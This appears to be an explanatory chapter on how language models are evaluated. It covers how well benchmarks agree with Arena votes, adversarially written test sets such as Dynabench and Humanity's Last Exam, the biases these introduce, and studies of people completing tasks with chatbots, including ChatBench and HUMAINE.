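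The 0.93 correlation covers models ranging from the strongest of early 2024 to some with a few billion parameters, with Arena scores from 927 to 1287. A range this wide makes a high correlation easier to get, since almost any sensible test would rank GPT-4o above MPT-7B-Chat. Among the ten models with the highest Arena scores in the published table, the correlation is only about 0.66 for the full suite, though it is still 0.92 for the hard subset. For an evaluator choosing between leading models, the correlation among those models alone is therefore more useful, though its confidence interval will be wide. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, an analysis of more than 40 benchmarks, found that overlooked choices of method can significantly change how well two benchmarks seem to agree.

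### Quality or imitation

High agreement with votes is good evidence that a test can predict votes, but weaker evidence that it measures quality, because the test and the voters may share faults.

Arena-Hard is open to this objection because it takes its prompts from the Arena, and its judge also gives detailed answers higher scores. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Style control removed the gain. A judge can also miss the same errors as a hurried voter. *LiveBench* (2024) gives preliminary evidence that a model that struggles with a hard mathematics or reasoning question also struggles to tell whether another answer to it is right.

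MixEval's answer keys give no credit for length or flattery, so its agreement with the Arena is better evidence that votes depend on real ability. But MixEval misses much of what makes an assistant pleasant to use. Ni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the scores of base models and their chat versions. They take this to mean that abilities learned before chat training may matter more to voters than what chat training adds. The correlation could also mean that MixEval scores barely reflect chat training, which users value highly.

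Some researchers fit a test to human preferences directly. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) weights the items in a set of benchmarks for audio models so that the weighted scores predict how satisfied people were. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) aims to build new benchmarks that rank models as a chosen group of people would. With enough adjustable weights, such a test can match the votes used to fit it without predicting anything else, so only its agreement with votes on models left out of the fitting is informative. That agreement would still reflect the voters' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

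One of the agents in *RSI Arena* chose prompts and versions of its model with a program trained to predict votes. By the agent's own measurement, the program agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone did. Comparing a new predictor with answer length is easy, and a predictor that does no better isn't worth using.

To check whether a test measures quality or imitates voters, an evaluator can collect battles in which a fact-check shows that voters chose the less accurate reply, and see which reply the test scores higher. If it scores the voters' choice higher, it is a good substitute for more votes, but if it scores the more accurate reply higher, it is a better measure of accuracy, though it will correlate less with the votes.

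### Scores in chat products

Evaluators usually run a task suite through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Most people use a chat website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software around the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether API scores carry over to chat interfaces. They took questions from nine benchmarks and sent each one to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface, within seconds of each other, and repeated each question five times. They opened a new chat for every question and switched off memory and, where they could, tools such as web search.

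Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the chat products, and all seven systems did better through the API. The largest gap for a ChatGPT model was 19 points, for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The order of models could also change. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8 to 91.5 percent, but lost in the chat product, 90.8 to 93.9 percent.

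The average rank correlation between the two ways of testing was 0.52. It was 0.11 on MMLU, where scores lay between about 92 and 96 percent, and 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent. Two runs of the same benchmark can therefore rank similar models differently, so a low correlation between a suite and votes on similar models doesn't prove that the two measure different things.

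Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests, but the gap in accuracy hardly changed. They can't rule out that the companies run slightly different models in their chat products. The gap matters more to a buyer than its cause. It also limits what a buyer can learn from Arena votes, because people cast them on the Arena's own site. A company buying chat subscriptions for its staff should test the product directly with a few hundred of its own questions, entered by hand if the terms of service forbid automated testing.

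## Having people write test questions against a live model

In human-and-model-in-the-loop evaluation, people write test questions while a live model answers them, and the organisers keep the questions the model gets wrong. The writers soon notice what the model gets wrong and can write harder questions of the same kind. New questions can't have leaked into the model's training data, and the test gets harder as models improve. But a test built from one model's mistakes is harder to interpret than an ordinary task suite.

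### A round on Dynabench

Dynabench, an open-source website from Facebook's AI research group and several universities, was built for this method. One of its first tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Kiela and colleagues describe how a round works:

1. The organisers connect a target model, chosen from the best available.
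2. The site shows a writer a passage and an answer to aim for, such as "contradiction".
3. The writer enters a statement for which that answer is correct, hoping that the model will choose another. The site shows the model's prediction at once, so the writer learns what confuses it.
4. Other people check the statements that fooled the model, in case the writer was wrong.
5. The organisers train a new model on the examples collected so far and start the next round with it.

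*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday. A writer entered "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." The passage implies this, but the model classified it as not implied.

Adversarial NLI, a 2020 data set, supplied the first three rounds of the inference task. People wrote its questions against BERT-Large in the first round and a group of RoBERTa-Large models in the other two, all very small by current standards. Models that scored above 90 percent on two ordinary inference tests scored no more than 50 percent on the second and third rounds, where guessing would score about 33. The ordinary tests had evidently overstated the models' ability, though part of the drop comes from choosing questions that similar models had already failed.

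The other three tasks were answering questions about a passage, detecting hate speech, and judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The hate speech team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. For about half of the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a second version with a small change that reversed the correct answer. A model that relies on particular words will tend to get one of the two versions wrong.

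### The validated model error rate

Dynabench measures how a model does against its writers with the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = model errors that other people confirm / all examples written

If writers produce 1,000 examples, believe that 150 of them fooled the model, and the checkers confirm 100, the rate is 10 percent. Kiela and colleagues gave these figures in 2021:

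| Task | Validated model error rate | Examples written | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.0% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.7% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Natural language inference | 33.2% | 170,294 | 4 |

The models behind these figures are long out of date, and the four rates aren't comparable because the tasks used different models and interfaces. The rate also depends on the writers. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowd workers did. An evaluator who wants to compare two models this way should assign the same writers to both at random, without saying which is which. Even then, 1,000 attempts on each model would not be enough to reliably distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 12 percent.

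The 33 percent figure is also puzzling because the four rounds behind it include the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, in which fewer than one in ten of the crowd workers' attempts were confirmed as successes. Unless the other rounds had very high rates, the two figures must count attempts differently. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by publishing the number of attempts and confirmed errors for each round.

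### What a usable example costs

Writing and checking an example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 on average, according to Kiela and colleagues, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference data sets. Suppose that $1.00 is the price of one attempt. The cost of an example that fools the model is then

cost per usable example = cost per attempt / validated model error rate

If one in three attempts produces a usable example, each usable example costs $3. At one in ten, each costs $10, so a test of 1,000 questions costs $10,000. At one in a hundred, the same test costs $100,000.

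Checking only the examples that seem to have fooled the model saves some of this money. Suppose an example costs $0.70 to write and $0.30 to check, and the checkers confirm half of the apparent errors. If one attempt in ten produces a confirmed error, each confirmed error takes ten attempts and two checks, which cost $7.60. Most of the money still goes on attempts the model answers correctly. Those attempts have some value as training data and are needed to calculate the error rate.

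Kiela and colleagues argue that the expense is justified because a test made this way may last longer. That could be true, but a $10 question would have to stay useful more than twenty times as long as a $0.50 one to cost less per year. The better argument for paying is that you learn almost nothing about a model from ordinary questions when it gets nearly all of them right.

### Unnatural questions, changing rounds and open-ended replies

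People trying to fool a model may write things that nobody would otherwise say, a risk Kiela and colleagues acknowledge. In the sentiment task, they found that writers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than writers who started from scratch. They also recommend combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones. They cite a question-answering experiment in which training only on adversarial questions made a model worse at ordinary questions, while training on both did not.

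A customer service model could fail on a third of a determined tester's questions but on only one in a hundred of its customers' questions, and a company choosing a model needs to know both failure rates. For a hate speech filter, the rate against testers is probably more important, because people who post hate speech try to get past the filter.

Changing the questions each round also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, as with LiveBench's monthly updates. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers in machine translation have coped with a new test set every year. They suggest testing each model on all the rounds so far, along with good fixed tests, and perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. This would show whether a new model fails at something an earlier one could do. The validated model error rate is harder to compare over time, because measuring it again requires a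 new set of writers, who may be better or worse at fooling models.

The objection about open-ended replies is the hardest to answer. The first four tasks all have short answers that are either right or wrong, but a request for a travel blog post does not. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning such tasks into multiple choice, or asking the question writer whether the reply is good enough. Multiple choice doesn't test whether the model can write. Asking the question writer has the same weaknesses as a preference vote, and if writers earn a bonus for each failure, they also have a reason to call a decent reply bad. Kiela and colleagues concede that open-ended tasks need more research.

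### Bias against the model in the loop

A test made up of questions that one model got wrong may be unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. The organisers keep only the 400 questions that A got wrong. B answers 150 of these correctly and scores 37.5 percent, while A scores zero, although both scored 60 percent on the full set.

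In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 models and four existing tests, using an automatic filter in place of human writers. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, removes the questions that most classifiers get right, and repeats this until few are left to remove. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter was based on that model.

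The ranking of the other models also depended on the filter. On one inference test, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full set of questions, but none scored above 45 percent on the questions left by the strongest filter. Guessing would score about 33 percent, so the models' scores fell in a narrow range where a few lucky answers could change the ranking.

There is less evidence on questions that people write, because few such data sets exist. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI that people had written against it, while most other models scored about as well as guessing. A model can only do reliably worse than guessing if someone has selected questions it gets wrong, so although these rounds were hard for all the models, they were unfairly hard for RoBERTa-Large.

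Kiela and colleagues recommend targeting several models of different designs at once. This spreads the penalty over more models, but a new model that wasn't a target still has an advantage over all of them. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has a similar problem because its developers kept revising it until two reference models did badly. The simplest precaution is to name the target models and leave them out of the ranking.

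### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Dynabench's makers hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which each round would lead to a better model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, examined whether this can continue indefinitely. Their analysis makes generous assumptions:

- A perfect model exists, so every question has a right answer that some model could give.
- In each round, developers build a model that is wrong on at most a small share ε of that round's data.
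- Writers find all of the model's mistakes, in proportion to how often they would occur in use.
- The next round's data combines the original questions with the mistakes of every model so far, and the final answer to a question is a majority vote of all the models.

Three rounds then help a great deal. Assume for simplicity that the original questions are typical of those that matter and that every part of the data has equal weight. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of all questions. Its mistakes make up half of the second round's data. The second model can be wrong on at most ε of the whole, so it is wrong on at most 2ε of that half. Both models are therefore wrong on at most

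ε × 2ε = 2ε²

of all questions. Similar reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. A vote of three is wrong only where at least two are, so its error is at most 11ε². If each model may be wrong 1 percent of the time, the vote is wrong at most 0.11 percent of the time.

Rounds after the third may reduce the error further, but there is no guarantee that it will keep shrinking towards zero. For any number of rounds, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of the questions, or about 0.001 percent in this example.

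The cause is that models forget earlier data. By the twentieth model, the data has 20 equal parts, so a model allowed to be wrong 5 percent of the time could fail every question in one of the earlier parts and still meet the standard.

This is a worst case, and a real benchmark could do better. To see how common the problem is, Shirali and colleagues simulated many rounds on one set of images and one set of inference questions, using software in place of writers. In both, the error of the vote levelled off above zero, although a perfect model existed. They also propose combining three benchmarks of three rounds each, which reduces the guaranteed error to a multiple of ε³. This design takes nine rounds of writing, and they acknowledge that extending it further may be impractical.

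The problem is much worse if some questions have no right answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have arbitrary answer keys, and that a model gets 98 percent of the other 900 right. It makes 18 real mistakes but also disagrees with the key on about 50 of the arbitrary questions. Nearly three quarters of the apparent mistakes that writers could collect are then worthless, and that share rises as the model improves. Shirali and colleagues prove that if arbitrary labels are more common than the error ε, they can make up a substantial part of the data for many rounds. Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where stronger filters left more questions on which human judges had disagreed. Other people therefore need to check the examples, especially in later rounds.

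### Twenty rounds with real writers

Wallace and colleagues ran the method for 20 rounds, far more than anyone had before. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and a simple task, which was to decide whether a passage implied a given statement. Three groups of about 100 to 120 crowd workers wrote the statements in parallel. The first group worked without a model, the second against a fixed model, and the third against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers in the second and third groups earned a bonus for each confirmed example that fooled the model.

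Each group wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 in all. At least three other workers then labelled each statement. A statement stayed in the data only if all three agreed, or if two more workers looked at it and four of the five agreed.

The final test had 979 statements about the same passages, written mostly by the researchers without a model. The best model trained on the third group's data got 84.4 percent right. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on the first group's data, which implies that the first group's model scored about 79 percent. Individual crowd workers averaged 93.2 percent.

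| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that passed the checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Accuracy when guessing the answer without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of ALBERT, a newer model, trained on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The second row suggests one reason for the improvement. Statements that people write without a model contain more accidental clues to the answer, so a model can learn to use the clues instead of reading the passage. The third row shows that the data also helped a model that hadn't been in the loop, but by less, reducing its errors by about 16 percent.

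The ordinary statements produced the better model for the first four rounds, so a team that stopped after three would have concluded that the method didn't work. The method's advantage appeared only after the point where the theorem stops guaranteeing progress. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns what a benchmark can guarantee in the worst case and the experiment measured one favourable case. The checks also threw out more than a third of the third group's statements, which probably removed much of the label noise that Shirali and colleagues warn about. The experiment didn't show that progress continues indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because the models had begun to level off, still well below human accuracy.

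The statements written against a model cost about twice as much each. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because accuracy with ordinary statements had levelled off and more of them would have added little. It is uncertain whether this would hold for a broader task. On two outside inference tests, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, so the improvement was limited to the ten passages. The hate speech task on Dynabench had a more encouraging result. After four rounds, its model scored 94 percent on a separate set of diagnostic tests and beat the models originally tested on them. However, the study had no comparison model trained on ordinary data.

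### From Dynabench to Humanity's Last Exam

MLCommons, an industry association known for its speed tests of AI hardware, later formed a working group to develop Dynabench. The association wanted Dynabench to host benchmarks for data sets and training methods as well as models. Dynabench also gained Dynaboard, which combines several measures of a model into one score.

Newer tests still select questions that models fail but usually leave out the retraining, which outsiders can't do with the leading commercial models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for it, including one on how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The site tried each question on several leading models before an expert could submit it. Experts could submit a short-answer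 question only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could be answered correctly by one model, to allow for a lucky guess.

The experts made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these questions and selected the best. There were about 28 attempts for each public question, although some of the accepted questions went into a private set, which the organisers keep to detect models that have overfitted to the public one. The prizes totalled $500,000, or about $200 for each public question. Contributors also became co-authors of the paper, which may have attracted many of them more than the money did.

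The launch scores allow a rough check for bias against the models used to filter the questions. The table gives results on the text-only questions, which all eight models could attempt.

| Model | Used as a filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
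| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

The filter models scored above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that solves a question on half of its attempts has an even chance of failing the one attempt that decides whether the question is included. Being a filter didn't obviously lower the weaker models' scores, since Grok 2 wasn't a filter and still scored below two models that were. Filtering is a more plausible explanation for the gap between o1 and o3-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models, because only o1 was used to reject questions it could answer, but the gap could also reflect a real difference in ability. Current models are newer than all the filters, so this bias should matter much less when ranking them, though a new model may fail some of the same questions as its predecessors.

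Selection also affects the results on confidence. Phan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was and found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But even a model whose confidence is perfectly accurate will get one in ten questions wrong when it is 90 percent sure, and the filter keeps that question while discarding the nine it gets right. The exam therefore exaggerates overconfidence, at least for the models used to filter the questions.

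Scores have risen a lot since the launch. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reports 46.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools such as web search. That model was already several versions old when the article appeared in November 2026, so the best current score is very likely higher. Voss also puts human experts more than 40 points ahead. That figure has to combine specialists who each answer questions in their own field, because the exam covers far more subjects than any one person has mastered.

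### Faulty questions that survive the filter

Almost any model will fail a question with a wrong answer key, so such a question passes the filter more easily than a sound one. If only 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, that would be 2,100 questions, equal to 16 percent of the 13,000 that the models failed. The human reviewers couldn't be expected to catch them all, because Phan and colleagues didn't require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

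After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and paid students to solve a sample of the questions in full. Their final audit estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had argued in July 2025 that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. In response, Phan and colleagues reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers, or 25 percent if a single dissenting expert counted. They argue that a lone reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles a question. This is a fair point, but an answer that several experts still dispute after hearing from its author is a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

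*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem in physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. If about 15 percent of all the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score only around 85 percent, compared with about 94 on MMLU. Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, that will correct faults and add questions. Like Dynabench, it would have repeated rounds, so anyone reporting a score would need to say which version it comes from.

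### Choosing how strict the filter is

The filter can also be much more lenient. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wanted easy questions that leading models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it if any model got it wrong even once. They also required that an ordinary person could solve it without special knowledge and would find a failure absurd. They grouped the final 544 questions into families of four closely related ones.

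They did the filtering in May and June 2026. By November, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, so the exam was nearly saturated by that usual measure. The same models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent on a stricter measure, which requires a model to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four related questions. The stricter score is more useful to someone automating a routine task, because a model that usually reads a form correctly can still cause problems every day.

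Organisers who use either kind of filter could reduce its bias by keeping a random sample of the questions that it rejects. In Humanity's Last Exam, about 19 percent of attempts defeated the models and 81 percent did not. A model's score on everything the experts wrote would be roughly

0.19 × score on the questions that passed the filter + 0.81 × score on the rejected sample

Including a sample of rejected questions gives the filter models credit for questions they could answer, so they are no longer at a disadvantage. Some bias would remain, because the experts wrote their questions while watching those particular models fail. A sample of 500 would be enough to estimate the part of the score that comes from rejected questions to within about 4 percentage points, and it would require no new questions from the experts.

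## Measuring several qualities while people use the model

People who open a chatbot usually want help with something, unlike the writers in Dynabench's adversarial rounds, who wanted the model to fail. An evaluator can reproduce ordinary use by giving people a task to do with a model and recording how well they do and what they think of the help. This costs far more than running a task suite, so it makes sense to ask about several qualities at once and to note who is answering.

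### Planning the study

The evaluator can assign tasks or let people bring their own. Assigned tasks can have known answers, so a program can grade what people submit. People behave more naturally with their own tasks, but they are usually the only ones who can judge the result.

Some participants should work without a model as a comparison group. Without that group, if people with a model get 75 percent of the answers right, the evaluator can't tell whether the model helped a lot or the questions were easy. The evaluator should also assign people to models at random and hide the models' names. Otherwise the most enthusiastic users may all pick the same famous model.

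The number of people needed depends on how finely the evaluator wants to divide the results. Suppose each person does one task and about half succeed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two models, the study needs roughly

people per model = 3.9 / 0.10² = 390

or 780 in all. Detecting the same difference separately in each of four age groups takes 3,120. It is therefore worth deciding early which groups matter, because a group that turns out to be interesting afterwards will usually be too small.

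Some tests described as interactive involve no people. In one test from *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model has 20 turns to solve a puzzle by asking yes-or-no questions to another model that has the solution. This measures how well a model seeks information, but not how well people can work with it.

### The same questions with and without a person

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement into conversations. They recruited 650 people through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online research. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some had to attempt each of the nine alone before using the chatbot, while others could use it straight away. Everyone earned $5 plus 10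 cents for each correct answer.

The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a person involved. When the model could reply only with the letter of an option, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when it could answer freely. Free answers are closer to what a chatbot user sees, so an evaluator who can't afford participants should at least let the model answer freely.

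GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered freely on their own, but by 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question themselves before using it. A company choosing between a large model and a cheap one could easily overpay if it looked only at the scores the models get on their own.

The model's accuracy also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with its help, with a correlation of about 0.45. Only a few people answered each question, which lowers the correlation, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise from these small samples would, by itself, have lowered it only to between 0.88 and 0.94.

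The conversations suggest why. In only 34 percent of them, the person entered the question more or less word for word, got an answer and submitted it. In over 300 conversations, someone using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in just 36 percent of these. More often, the person had asked a slightly different question, for example by leaving out a number the problem needed.

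Even so, the chatbots helped much more than they hurt. People who had first answered alone corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who got 55 of 100 questions right alone would end up with about 74 right.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data to separate each person's ability to answer alone from their ability to answer with a model. After adjusting for question difficulty, they estimated an average gain of 24 points from GPT-4o and 16 from Llama, with overlapping intervals. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.64 among the people whose solo ability the researchers could measure best. Someone who knows a subject may therefore still be mediocre at getting help from a chatbot, which makes subject experts an uncertain stand-in for ordinary users.

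The two analyses seem to disagree about whether people using GPT-4o do better than GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann report that they do, with GPT-4o alone scoring 71 percent. Chang and colleagues found that people with GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57 percent of questions and better on 15 percent. The two models' solo scores are 32 points apart in the reanalysis instead of 25, so the reanalysis probably counted solo answers differently. Any claim that people improve or worsen a model's results depends on how its solo answers are counted, so the evaluator should state the method used.

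### When the person has to describe the problem

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, used a task closer to daily life. It gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios and asked what they would do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants also listed the conditions they had considered. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group.

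Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people who used a model made no better medical decisions than people who used traditional methods. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information. Existing benchmarks and simulated users had not predicted these problems.

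The results may differ from ChatBench's because of what people had to type. ChatBench participants could enter the whole question, which contained everything the model needed, whereas someone describing an illness has to guess which symptoms matter. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the size of the effects has probably changed.

Simulated users would make such studies much cheaper. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using the conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 when the chatbot was GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it was Llama. But Llama's accuracy when it gave free-form answers without a user already had a correlation of 0.61 with real users' accuracy, so the simulated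 user added very little for Llama. Before training, the simulator's main fault was that it didn't make human mistakes, which made the chatbots look too helpful. An evaluator could use a simulated user to try out a study's design, but would still need real people to get the result.

### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* introduces HUMAINE, a framework that lets people choose their own topics and asks for opinions instead of answers. It covers 28 models and 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups. The US and the UK each have three age bands and four ethnic groups, and there are three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

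A participant chats with two unnamed models side by side, and each message goes to both. The conversation must last at least three turns, and the median was six, far more than in a typical Arena battle. The participant then picks a winner or declares a tie on five questions:

- **Core task performance and reasoning:** how well the model does the task and understands it
- **Communication style and presentation:** its language, tone, personality and level of detail
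- **Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness:** how smoothly it handles the conversation and responds to the user
- **Trust, ethics and safety:** how reliable, open and safe it seems
- **Overall winner:** which model the participant prefers, all things considered

Sending each message to both models keeps the user's side of the conversation the same, but a follow-up question may fit one reply and make little sense after the other.

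The scores come from the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for ties. If η is model A's advantage over model B for a particular voter, then

chance that A wins = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

chance of a tie = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

and B wins the rest. Each of the five questions has its own ν, which is large if people often declare a tie. The advantage depends on the voter's groups:

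η = (A's strength − B's strength) + (A's adjustment − B's adjustment) / √3

A model's adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, divided by √3 to keep the total on the same scale as a single number. The fit pulls the adjustments towards zero unless the votes support them, which stops a few odd votes from creating a large group difference. For the overall ranking, the researchers weight the groups by their share of the census population, so a small group doesn't gain influence just because many of its members took part.

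People declared a tie in 10 percent of comparisons on the overall question and 65 percent on trust, ethics and safety. The next table shows how ties affect a modest advantage of η = 0.2, with ν set to produce ties at about those rates.

| Question | ν | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's score, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall winner | 0.22 | 54% | 10% | 36% | 58.9% |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 3.71 | 21% | 65% | 14% | 53.5% |

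Model A is better by the same amount in both rows, but so many trust votes are ties that its lead there nearly disappears. Collecting as many decided votes on trust as on the overall question would take about 2.6 times as many comparisons. Even that might not help much, because most conversations give a model no chance to be dangerous or dishonest. The researchers suggest testing such qualities with special scenarios, like requests for advice where a mistake would have serious consequences.

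Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6 percent chance of being the best of the 28 models. Other models' ranks varied more by question. Grok-3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication and fluidity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was second on fluidity and twelfth on trust. The paper is inconsistent about communication: it puts Gemini first on every question but later states that a DeepSeek model leads on communication.

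### Differences between groups of raters

Age made the largest difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Magistral Medium ranked first with people aged 18 to 34 but fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with older people in both countries. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5 percent on the overall question compared with 9.7 percent for the youngest.

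Some of these shifts must be due to chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 160 per model. By the rule of thumb for Arena scores, that gives an interval of about 54 points either way, although borrowing information across groups narrows it. Ranks shifted by only 1.3 places across ethnic groups, which had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the shift by age. But it could easily explain one model moving two places in a single group.

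Narrower groups have far fewer observations. The UK data contain only 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK. HUMAINE's statistical model handles this by adding up the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, which assumes that politics matters in the same way across ages and ethnicities. The researchers tested this assumption on how often people declared ties, and found that particular combinations of groups accounted for 7 to 50 percent of the variation, depending on the pair of traits and the country.

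Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may also have preferred different models because they asked about different things, rather than because their tastes differ. An evaluator could separate these two explanations by giving every group the same tasks or by comparing the groups within each topic.

Differences in topic also complicate comparisons between HUMAINE and the Arena. About 72 percent of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information, only 2.4 percent were for technical help, and health was the most common subject. Arena voters ask much more about programming. If a model ranks higher in one than in the other, the topics could be a reason, as could the sample of people.

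### How separate the qualities are

HUMAINE's four specific questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, and rated the models on 30 scales. Factor analysis showed that people hardly distinguished between many of the scales. When the researchers tried to fit five separate qualities, the estimated correlation between effectiveness at the task and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so this suggested that the two sets of ratings were measuring the same thing.

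The researchers then chose four qualities, based partly on the evidence and partly on judgement, but these still overlap. A participant who enjoyed a conversation may well favour that model on every question, and asking all five questions at the end of the same chat makes this more likely. An evaluator can check for overlap by asking different people about different qualities. If the rankings are nearly the same, the evaluator can drop some questions and spend the money on more participants.

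Prolific's staff produced HUMAINE, and the company supplied the participants. HUMAINE argues that evaluations need carefully recruited samples, which Prolific sells access to. The company has released the data, so outsiders can check the calculations, but not how a different panel would have voted. Weighting by age, ethnicity and politics doesn't make people who do paid studies online typical of everyone else. For example, a retired person on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most retired people. ChatBench also used Prolific, so it shares this weakness.

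HUMAINE's roughly 24,000 comparisons would have cost about £54,000 in pay, at £9 an hour and about 15 minutes per conversation. Few evaluators can spend that much, but a study of three models and two groups of users needs only a small fraction of it.

### Ratings on a scale or votes between two replies

A vote shows which of two replies is better but not whether either is any good. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked how to make a good campfire. The model replied that the important things to consider are the type of wood, the size of the fire and the location. This reply could win a vote against a worse one, but the user would still not know how to build a fire.

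They therefore had people rate single replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Four models answered instructions from seven collections, and two groups of human raters and two LLM judges scored the replies. GPT-4 was best overall, but Claude v1.3 had the highest averages for understandability and harmlessness. The ratings also showed that all the models had room to improve, mainly in helpfulness and conciseness. Votes between pairs of replies can't show this, because the average win rate is always 50%, however good the replies are.

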